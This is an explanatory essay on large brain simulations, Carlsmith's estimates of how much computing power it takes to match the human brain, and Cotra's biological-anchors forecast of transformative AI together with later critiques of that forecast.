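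The largest simulation built from scans of the human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran it on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, China. They used magnetic resonance scans to divide the brain into about 20,000 small blocks, gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter, and based the chance of a connection between two blocks on scans of the brain's fibres. They drew the strength and delay of each synapse at random.

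The two simulations differ far less in operations per second than in number of neurons. Fugaku performed an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and LineShine 24.4 × 10¹⁵, little more than three times as many, although the network simulated on LineShine has over 9,000 times as many neurons. Fugaku's operations were used to simulate the detail inside each cell.

Feng and colleagues mostly report how efficiently the computer worked. When they made both the network and the machine 128 times larger, the computing time stayed between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds. They also compared a normal version of the simulated brain with an epileptic one by plotting the spikes of 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million. The normal neurons fired steadily, while many of the epileptic ones fired in irregular clusters.

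CerebroSim doesn't learn, because its synapses never change. Feng and colleagues left such changes out because they think biologists don't yet know enough to set the rules for a whole brain. Fixed synapses also let the program use less memory, since it can recreate a neuron's connections from a random seed whenever the neuron fires instead of storing them. In a test on less than 1% of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method would fail if experience changed the synapses, because the seed couldn't reproduce those changes.

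CerebroSim has as many neurons as the human brain and matches the lower estimate of its synapses. The Compass run had more of both, but CerebroSim's wiring roughly follows human anatomy, so it comes closer to testing whether brain size is enough for general capability. Nobody has shown that CerebroSim lacks general capability, because nobody gave it a task. But its synaptic strengths are random, it has had no chance to learn a language or how to use a tool, and there is no reason to think it could do anything a person can. It is almost the same as the network of random values that disproves the literal claim that size is enough.

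Defenders of the more careful version of the claim can fairly reply that the network needs adequate training, and none of these runs tests that version. But the runs do suggest how hard it would be to train a network the way a child learns. At the speed of the 2012 Compass run, simulating ten years of experience would take more than 15,000 years. The macaque model simulates time a hundred times faster, but it would still need 150 years.

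### Synapses per neuron

Even before anyone asks about learning, "the size of a brain" means something different for each of these systems.

| System | Kind of figure | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, 2012 | Run | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 256 |
| Darwin Monkey | Capacity | over 2 billion | about 100 billion | about 50 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Run | 9 million | 26 billion | about 2,900 |
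| Random network on Leonardo | Run | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | 11,250 |
| Cortex-sized network on JUPITER | Projection | 20 billion | 100 trillion | about 5,000 |
| CerebroSim | Run | 86 billion | 100 trillion | about 1,200 |
| Human brain | – | 86 billion | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | about 1,200 to 12,000 |

The last column is the number of synapses divided by the number of neurons. This ratio is 50 for Darwin Monkey (100 billion divided by 2 billion) and about 2,900 for the mouse model (26 billion divided by 9 million), and it would be 5,000 for the JUPITER network (100 trillion divided by 20 billion). Darwin Monkey has room for more than 200 times as many neurons as the mouse model, but only about four times as many synapses. If each of its neurons had about 5,900 synapses, as in the Jülich macaque model, it would run out of synapses after 17 million neurons, less than 1% of the neurons it has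 room for.

The number of synapses alone doesn't establish a simulation's size either. Compass, CerebroSim and the JUPITER network all have about 10¹⁴ synapses, but their neuron counts range from 20 billion to 530 billion. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists two older simulations with similar neuron counts: IBM's simulation of a cat's visual cortex, with 1.6 billion, and a network on Japan's K computer, with 1.9 billion. The second had over 12 times as many synapses.

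Golosio and colleagues found that a very large network needs memory mainly for its synapses and very little for the neurons themselves. Engineers can therefore reach a high neuron count by giving each neuron few synapses. Darwin Monkey has about twice as many neurons as Intel's Hala Point, which Live Science names as the previous record holder, but it may well have fewer synapses than Hala Point's 128 billion.

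### Instruments for studying brains

Most people who build these systems would probably consider a test of general capability irrelevant to their aims. The Allen Institute's Anton Arkhipov and his colleagues want to use the mouse cortex to study how a seizure spreads, how Alzheimer's disease damages a network or how brain waves affect attention, and to test ideas that would otherwise each require an experiment on real tissue. Arkhipov calls the Fugaku run a technical milestone, and his Japanese colleague Tadashi Yamazaki calls it "only the first step". IBM wanted to design a chip. Zhejiang University has wider aims, and presents Darwin Monkey as both a laboratory for brain research and a step towards human-like AI. So far, the only reasoning it can cite as progress towards human-like AI is DeepSeek's.

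A simulation of this kind should be judged by whether it behaves like the brain it represents. Simulations still fall short by this standard too, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and the signals that brain scanners record.

The builders also have a scientific reason for wanting large simulations. Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, says in Tangermann's article that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones". *Spiking neural networks reach a new level*, from the European brain research platform EBRAINS, makes a related case for models with the full natural density of neurons and synapses, which let researchers study interactions across large networks.

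A small network can mislead because its neurons share more of their inputs than neurons in a large network do. If each of N neurons receives K inputs from senders picked at random, two neurons have about K²/N senders in common. With 11,250 inputs each, two neurons in a network of 112,500 share about 1,125 senders, a tenth of their input, so they tend to fire together merely because the network is small. In the 230-million-neuron network, they share less than one sender on average. A modeller could give the small network's neurons fewer inputs, but would then have to strengthen each input to keep the neurons firing, which also changes how the network behaves.

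Diesmann has a good case that some kinds of activity appear, or appear correctly, only in large networks. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, whom Tangermann also quotes, replies that even with simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain". The two views are compatible. If Diesmann is right, a model that is too small will get some of the brain's activity wrong, which is a reason to think an accurate simulation has to be large. But a machine that doesn't imitate a brain may not need that activity.

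## Estimating the human brain's computing power

A machine could do a brain's work without imitating the brain, so it may need far less computing power than an accurate simulation would. The more useful number is the computing power sufficient for the brain's tasks. Joseph Carlsmith set out to estimate that number in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted the figure for its forecasts of AI. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts.

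He asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, given the right software, including the parameters of a trained network. Such tasks include reading about a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, or reviewing a paper for *Nature* within a week. Only inputs and outputs matter, so the machine may work quite differently inside.

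Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computing power to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is steel. If you can work out how many bricks do the job of the steel, you may learn that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better design would need fewer.

Simulating the brain is a different problem from performing the same tasks, and the computing power required depends on the level of detail. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the brain as interacting populations of neurons would take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and that following single molecules would take 10⁴³. A machine that only has to perform the tasks can ignore any detail that doesn't affect them.

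The estimate also assumes that the machine has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy, which is often untrue. Eugene Izhikevich, who built an early large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic strengths, so his program regenerated the connections at every step, much as CerebroSim does. Even a correct figure in FLOP/s therefore wouldn't settle whether a particular computer is good enough.

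### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to reproduce the signals that brain cells send each other. A process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only if it changes those signals, so a model can leave out much of the cell's chemistry. The core of the estimate is a product of three numbers:

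FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Product (FLOP/s) | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

All of these inputs are plausible, yet the results differ by a factor of 10,000. Multiplying the logarithmic midpoints of the ranges gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 10, or roughly 10¹⁵.

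The spike rate is lower than in many older estimates, some of which assumed 100 per second. Spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second for each neuron in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted still preferred rates of up to 10 per second, which would raise the top of the range to 10¹⁸.

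The number of FLOP per spike depends on how much of a synapse's behaviour the model includes. In the simplest model, a spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues handles spikes in nearly this way. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer, allows 40 FLOP to model how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 more for learning. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers both and leaves some room for other complications.

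A model must also calculate when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but the model may have to update every neuron many times a second, whether or not a spike arrives. For 10¹¹ neurons, the cost again depends on the detail:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple function of the summed input, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
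| Izhikevich's spiking model, updated every millisecond | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions, updated every 0.1 milliseconds | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |

The agreement between this range and the one for synapses is weaker evidence than it seems. Carlsmith says that he chose the limits partly by judgement and that they aren't fully independent.

He expects the brain's other signals to add little, because they tend to be slower, rarer or less precise than spikes. For example, a neuron may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of neuropeptides. Randi and colleagues did find fast neuropeptide signals in the worm, which is a reason for caution, though perhaps a small one for a much larger brain.

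The method's main weakness is that nobody knows which events a model has to include. The calculation above counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. If the model had to update every synapse every millisecond, it would need between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update.

### A region, an energy budget and a communication network

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye that begins to process what we see. He assumed that it detects edges and movement, and knew from robot vision that one such detection takes about 100 calculations. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. With ten detections per second for each fibre, it performs

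10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ calculations per second.

The brain is a thousand to a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up an estimate of the retina's computing power by these factors gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain.

More recent neural networks predict the spikes that the retina sends. Running them for a whole retina would take about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. The retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light, but Carlsmith finds it surprising that these functions would increase the computation needed ten-thousandfold or more. He suspects that part of the gap arises because Moravec estimated what it would take to do the retina's job, while the networks reproduce its spikes.

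Carlsmith also makes an estimate by comparing the visual cortex with EfficientNet-B2, an object-recognition network that uses 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, he multiplies this by 100 because human vision is better than the network's, and assumes that the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, and other assumptions widen the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up". He also doubts that they always have a true value, and compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

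The limit method uses physics. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k·T·ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

An ordinary operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least eight bits, so an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could perform at most about 10²¹ such operations per second. Existing designs for multiplying circuits erase about 512 bits per operation, which lowers the limit to about 10¹⁹.

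These figures would be a strict upper limit only if the brain's operations erased bits as a computer's do. In theory, a machine can do long calculations while erasing almost no bits. The brain seems unlikely to come close to this, since a single spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. This argument from the brain's inefficiency seems stronger than one from Landauer's principle alone, and Carlsmith thinks so too.

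The communication method infers the brain's computing power from how quickly it moves information. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives two examples. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain communicates no better than a V100, a graphics processor that performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This suggests that the brain needs no more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts treated each spike at a synapse as one message and estimated that the brain sends between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ messages per second. Leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP per comparable message, which put the brain between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

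The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith did not check either one. Both also assume that the brain balances communication and computing roughly as a computer does, which is what we would want to find out.

| Method | FLOP/s for the brain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Nobody knows which biological details matter |
| Functional, from the retina | 10¹² to 10²⁰ | The retina may be unlike the rest of the brain |
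| Functional, from the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | The region does much more than classify images |
| Limit | at most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ | The brain's operations may not erase bits as a computer's do |
| Communication | up to 10¹⁴, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | The brain may balance communication and computing differently |

### Why 10¹⁵ seemed likely to be enough

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for a machine to match the human brain, and he sees a less than 10% chance that it would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He based these probabilities on his own judgement of the methods, giving most weight to the mechanistic one.

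The middle of the mechanistic range is 10¹⁵, and Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one. One argument for going lower is that neurons seem to duplicate each other's work. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network with thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. Single neurons are noisy, so a brain may need many of them to represent one quantity reliably, while a digital computer can just store the number. Unlike an engineer, evolution was also limited to slow cells, a small energy supply and a compact genome, and could only modify existing designs.

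If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do the tasks the way the brain does them, then the tasks require at most that much, and a more efficient method would need less.

The argument from duplicated work is weaker for a machine that has to learn. Adam Marblestone, another of the advisers, raised the possibility that the brain has so many neurons and synapses because a large number makes it more likely to find a good solution while learning. Removing the surplus might then leave a machine that could do its current tasks but not learn new ones, which Carlsmith's question also covers. Carlsmith's experts also weren't a representative sample, and he acknowledges that the way he found them may have favoured low estimates.

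### The cost of imitating one neuron

The best-known argument for a much higher estimate comes from an experiment on a single simulated cell. David Beniaguev and colleagues (preprint 2019; *Neuron* 2021) trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from the cortex. They used a model because nobody can record all the inputs of a living neuron. Each network received the same incoming spikes as the model and had to predict, for each millisecond, the model's voltage and whether it would fire.

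A small network failed to imitate the model neuron, but one with seven layers succeeded, with a typical error of 0.7 millivolts. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which respond more strongly to an incoming signal when the cell's voltage is already raised, so inputs affect one another. Without these receptors' currents in the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate it.

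Carlsmith works out what the seven-layer network costs to run. It has 1,278 inputs and 128 channels in each layer, and each channel takes in 35 steps of recent activity. Each millisecond therefore requires

1,278 × 35 × 128 + 6 × (128 × 35 × 128) ≈ 9 million

multiplications, each followed by an addition. That comes to about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron, some 17,000 times the cost of a Hodgkin–Huxley model. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central figure. Nothing about the brain has changed between the two estimates. The unit of comparison has moved from a spike at a synapse to a network that reproduces a cell's output.

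Such a network measures how hard the neuron is to predict, which may differ from how much useful work the neuron does. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with the V100, a chip whose performance is known. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, and its clock ticks 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 200,000 times what it can do. Similarly, when enthusiasts simulated the transistors of a 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s, the simulation ran at about a thousandth of the original speed, on a computer with a clock about a thousand times faster.

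Weather is an even clearer case. Forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work.

The amount of computing needed to imitate a neuron also depends on the model used. In the 2019 version of their paper, Beniaguev and colleagues reported that their network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model it copied. Both models imitated the same cell doing the same thing, so at most one of them could require the amount of computing the cell itself performs. The researchers treat the size of their network as an upper limit, since a smaller one might do as well.

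The shape of a neuron is another reason to expect it to need less computation. Its inputs arrive on branches, and each branch can combine its inputs in a nonlinear way. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and that an addition takes 1 FLOP and a nonlinear step takes 10. If the branches do no nonlinear processing, the neuron needs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP per update. With ten nonlinear branches of 100 inputs each, it needs 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more junctions than inputs, so even a neuron with the most elaborate tree would need about 11 times as much computation as one without nonlinear branches.

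This is a good argument against the figure of 2 × 10²¹, but it doesn't support the figure of 10¹⁵. It compares branching neurons with a model that already does an addition for every input at every update. At one update per millisecond, that model needs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the brain even without branches.

Beniaguev and colleagues suggested, as a direct test, teaching a real pyramidal neuron a task that their kind of network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would show that the cell's complexity is useful for computation. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could learn such a task.

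### Energy per operation

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 have not narrowed the range much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, with a central value of 10¹⁶. This range comes from older literature and, as with earlier estimates, is wide because it depends on what is counted. Counting spikes at synapses gives the low end, and the total rises if one adds the processing on a neuron's branches and then slower chemical signals.

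The newer work pays more attention to energy. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, calculates the energy the brain uses for each synaptic operation, meaning one spike arriving at one synapse. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, an average of 0.7 spikes per second and a power of 20 watts, the brain performs

0.7 × 10¹⁴ / 20 = 3.5 × 10¹²

operations per joule at the low end, and ten times as many at the high end. One operation therefore costs between 0.03 and 0.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Since the calculation divides the brain's entire power among its synapses, these figures also include the energy that keeps the cells alive.

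Most of the 170 AI processors in Olin-Ammentorp's comparison perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers match or exceed that figure. He expects the gap between chips and the brain to shrink, and perhaps to close within a decade. Sharma also assumes that the brain runs on 20 watts, but counts so many more operations per second that the two estimates of its efficiency don't overlap. By Sharma's estimate, the brain is far more efficient than any chip in ordinary use.

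| Unit | Human brain | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic operations per joule (Olin-Ammentorp) | 3.5 to 35 trillion | Mostly below 3.5 trillion, with some above |
| FLOP per joule (Sharma) | 50 to 5,000 trillion | About 1 trillion in sustained use, up to 40 trillion at peak |
| Joules per word (Olin-Ammentorp) | About 6 | Fewer, for language models that serve many users at once |

The last row reverses the ranking. People speak about 200 words a minute, and in that time a brain running on 20 watts uses 1,200 joules, or 6 per word. The 12 language models in the comparison used less energy per word. The comparison is harsh on the brain, because the 1,200 joules also cover seeing, listening and keeping the body upright.

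The machines' advantage also depends on handling many requests together. A processor has to fetch a model's parameters from memory before using them, which takes nearly the same energy for one user as for many. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token (a word or part of a word) as roughly m + k/b, where b is the number of requests handled together, k is the shared energy and m is the extra energy for each request. With a single user, all of k is spent on that user. A brain serves only one person and is efficient anyway, probably because its synapses both store and process information.

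### Hardware without the software

Carlsmith's estimate supports a rough upper bound on the hardware needed to run a machine with the brain's abilities. By this estimate, there is a slightly better than even chance that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and a better than 90% chance that 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times more, is enough.

In 2020, reaching 10¹⁵ FLOP/s took about ten V100s, at roughly $10,000 each. According to Sharma, a single accelerator in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, new in 2026, peaks at about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That peak is for 4-bit numbers, while Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be adequate, so the comparison somewhat overstates the newer chip's advantage. Even the cautious figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s would take only about 20,000 such accelerators. Memory might still be a bottleneck, but a shortage of FLOP/s is unlikely to prevent anyone from running a brain-scale machine.

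The estimate doesn't cover the software. CerebroSim ran at about 24 times Carlsmith's central figure, but its synaptic strengths were random. Researchers modelling the worm have ample computing power but still have no program that behaves like one.

Developers can create software by training a neural network, but training takes far more computing than running the trained network. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Hardware that could run a network with human abilities may therefore exist long before anyone can afford to train one or knows what to train it on.

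The estimate also does not show that a machine needs as much computing power as the brain to have general capability, since a better program might need much less.

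## A forecast built on the brain, and how it fared

Long before Carlsmith's report, Hans Moravec, who made the estimate from the retina, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used similar figures and the trend in hardware to predict when machines would match people. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as able as a person in all areas, would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil predicted in about 2000 that it would arrive in the late 2020s. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, two years before Moravec's first date, but nobody had a program that could use it to do a person's work.

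A forecast from hardware alone also ignores the cost of training. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built her forecast around that cost in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), using Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power as one input. She defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI that would raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

### Six anchors

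Cotra first asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Nobody had trained such a model, so she used quantities from biology as starting points, or anchors, and gave each a probability of being about right.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
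| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's FLOP/s | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's FLOP/s and the size of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's FLOP/s | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's FLOP/s | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computing in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | – | Higher still | 10% |

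The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Suppose a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby into a fully productive adult. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the total is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

That was only about ten times the training compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft. Cotra thought it far too low, because existing models needed much more experience than any person gets. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also start out with knowledge that evolution built in. She set the median a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary. She also reasoned that if a cheap training run were enough, some company would already have paid for one, so she cut the probability of amounts that companies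 could easily afford. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computing in all nervous systems at a typical moment. She assumed that our average ancestor was tiny and used nematodes, the group of worms that includes *C. elegans*, as a stand-in. With 10²¹ animals performing 10⁴ FLOP/s each, the total is

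10¹⁶ s × 10²¹ × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

(Some later accounts of the report give 10⁴³ or 10⁴⁵.) The figure covers only nervous systems, and a computer that re-ran evolution would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings, which could take far more computation. But engineers could use smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness than natural evolution had, so the estimate could be too low or too high.

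The genome anchor starts from the size of the human genome, about 750 million bytes. Cotra used that number as the model's parameter count but still assumed it would run at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain. She doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact, and she argued against the anchor by considering mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. If genome size determined the cost of training, a model with a tenth of a mouse's brainpower could have learned to pick up new video games quickly for about $2.25 million in 2020, but researchers had tried to build models that learn this way and failed.

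The three neural network anchors have 65% of the weight, and they are where the brain matters most. They use the same 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which Cotra set above the brain's figure because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter on each pass, and a model working at human speed might make between 0.1 and 10 passes a second. That allows anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She settled on about 3 × 10¹⁴, which is within the range of estimates for the brain's synapses. The training compute is then

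C = F × H × D

where F is the model's FLOP per second of experience, D is the number of training examples, and H is the horizon, the length of one example in seconds. D grows with the number of parameters P, roughly as P^0.8. The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once, while a model that learns to run a company might have to wait a year.

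Cotra said her biggest source of uncertainty was which horizon a transformative model would need. Her short, medium and long horizons have medians of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. At the medium horizon, one nine-hour example takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 32,000 seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP corresponds to about 10¹⁴ examples.

David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he objected to mixing the anchors because the frameworks contradict one another. For example, a transformative model can't need both 3 × 10¹⁴ and 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters. A weighted mixture is a reasonable way to record doubt about which framework is right, but it can't make any of them more reliable.

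### From a quantity of computing to a date

To get a date, Cotra estimated when someone could afford the required computing. Three trends bring that date closer: a dollar buys more computing each year, developers spend more on their largest training runs, and better algorithms need less computing. Forecasters combine the three into "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms.

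In Cotra's spreadsheet, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and the price of computing halves every 2.5 years. The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the leading economy's annual output. Better algorithms halve the amount of computing required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit.

The medium-horizon anchor shows how the parts fit together. By 2044, prices have halved 7.6 times since 2025, so a dollar buys about 190 times as much computing. One per cent of the American economy, growing at 3% a year, is about $430 billion. The largest affordable training run is therefore

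4 × 10¹⁷ × 190 × 4.3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Meanwhile, algorithms have improved a thousandfold, the limit Cotra set for this anchor. That takes 20 years if the compute required halves every two years, and it lowers the requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, so the two lines cross in about 2044. This estimate uses only the middle of each range. Cotra's full calculation includes the more demanding anchors and a 10% chance that none of them is enough, which both make the date later. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

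Cotra also checked whether the framework gave sensible results for existing machines. It implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She thought this did not obviously conflict with what the models could do. The check is weak because nobody knows how to rank a language model against an animal with such different abilities.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

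In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, attacked the whole approach in a fictional dialogue. He argued that the amount of a resource the brain uses is a poor guide to how much a different design needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would have predicted AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought operations per second were no better a guide, because researchers who invent and improve programs use computing in an entirely different way from evolution or a growing child. He also noted that Cotra's date was about 30 years away, as the dates in AI forecasts had often been.

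Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that the comparison with power would be worth making if AI systems had reliably improved as they used more power, and had begun to see and to recognise speech just as their power use approached the brain's. Something like this had happened with computing, which is a good reason to forecast from computing rather than from power. But it shows only that more computing helps, and a machine could still need far more or far less of it than the brain uses.

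Karnofsky's main reply was that Cotra's method puts bounds on when transformative AI will arrive rather than pinpointing the date. He agreed that developers would probably not create it through the crude training runs that Cotra described. But he argued that if such a run would work, somebody will probably have tried it or found a cheaper way by the time anyone can afford it, so the year it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit. He put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

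An upper limit of this kind depends on a version of the sufficiency claim, namely that brain-scale computing will be enough once researchers have had decades to work on the software. It doesn't depend on the necessity claim, so it would still hold if transformative AI arrived very early. Yudkowsky had already argued that even sufficiency was doubtful. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

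Karnofsky also used the method to argue against early dates. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%, partly because he thought nobody would be able to afford long-horizon training by then. This argument works only if the machine really needs that much computing, which is close to the necessity claim, so Yudkowsky's objection fully applies.

### Algorithms that improved too fast

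Transformative AI in Cotra's sense hasn't arrived, so 2052 could still turn out to be right. Some forecasters who use her definition expect it in the 2040s. But in 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, and many others now expect AGI sooner than that.

In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He concluded that Cotra had been right about most things, including the importance of computing and the growth in spending, but that one bad estimate had made the predicted date wrong. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had expected about 3.6-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which had become 200% more efficient each year instead of the expected 30%.

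Cotra's estimate came mainly from one study, by Hernandez and Brown, of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less training compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can yet do. Alexander explains that Cotra should have assumed faster progress, because matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the most advanced models had plenty of room to improve. A 200% gain each year halves the requirement about every seven and a half months, so even the unadjusted AlexNet trend would have been too slow.

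Alexander's figure of 3.6 is doubtful, because he uses the same number for the actual growth in computing before any allowance for algorithms. Cotra's settings for the medium-horizon anchor after 2025 give only about 2.6-fold growth a year. Alexander's data come from *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, John Crox's 2025 update of a later model by Tom Davidson, which extended Cotra's. The update gives about 12-fold growth a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original. On these figures, Cotra's error was, if anything, larger than Alexander suggests.

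Alexander also says the corrected growth figures moved Davidson's forecast to 2030. In Crox's account, they move it only from 2040 to late 2034, and the rest of the change comes from a new estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate. So a forecaster who had the right growth rates in 2020 would have come much closer to today's forecasts, but would still have predicted a later date.

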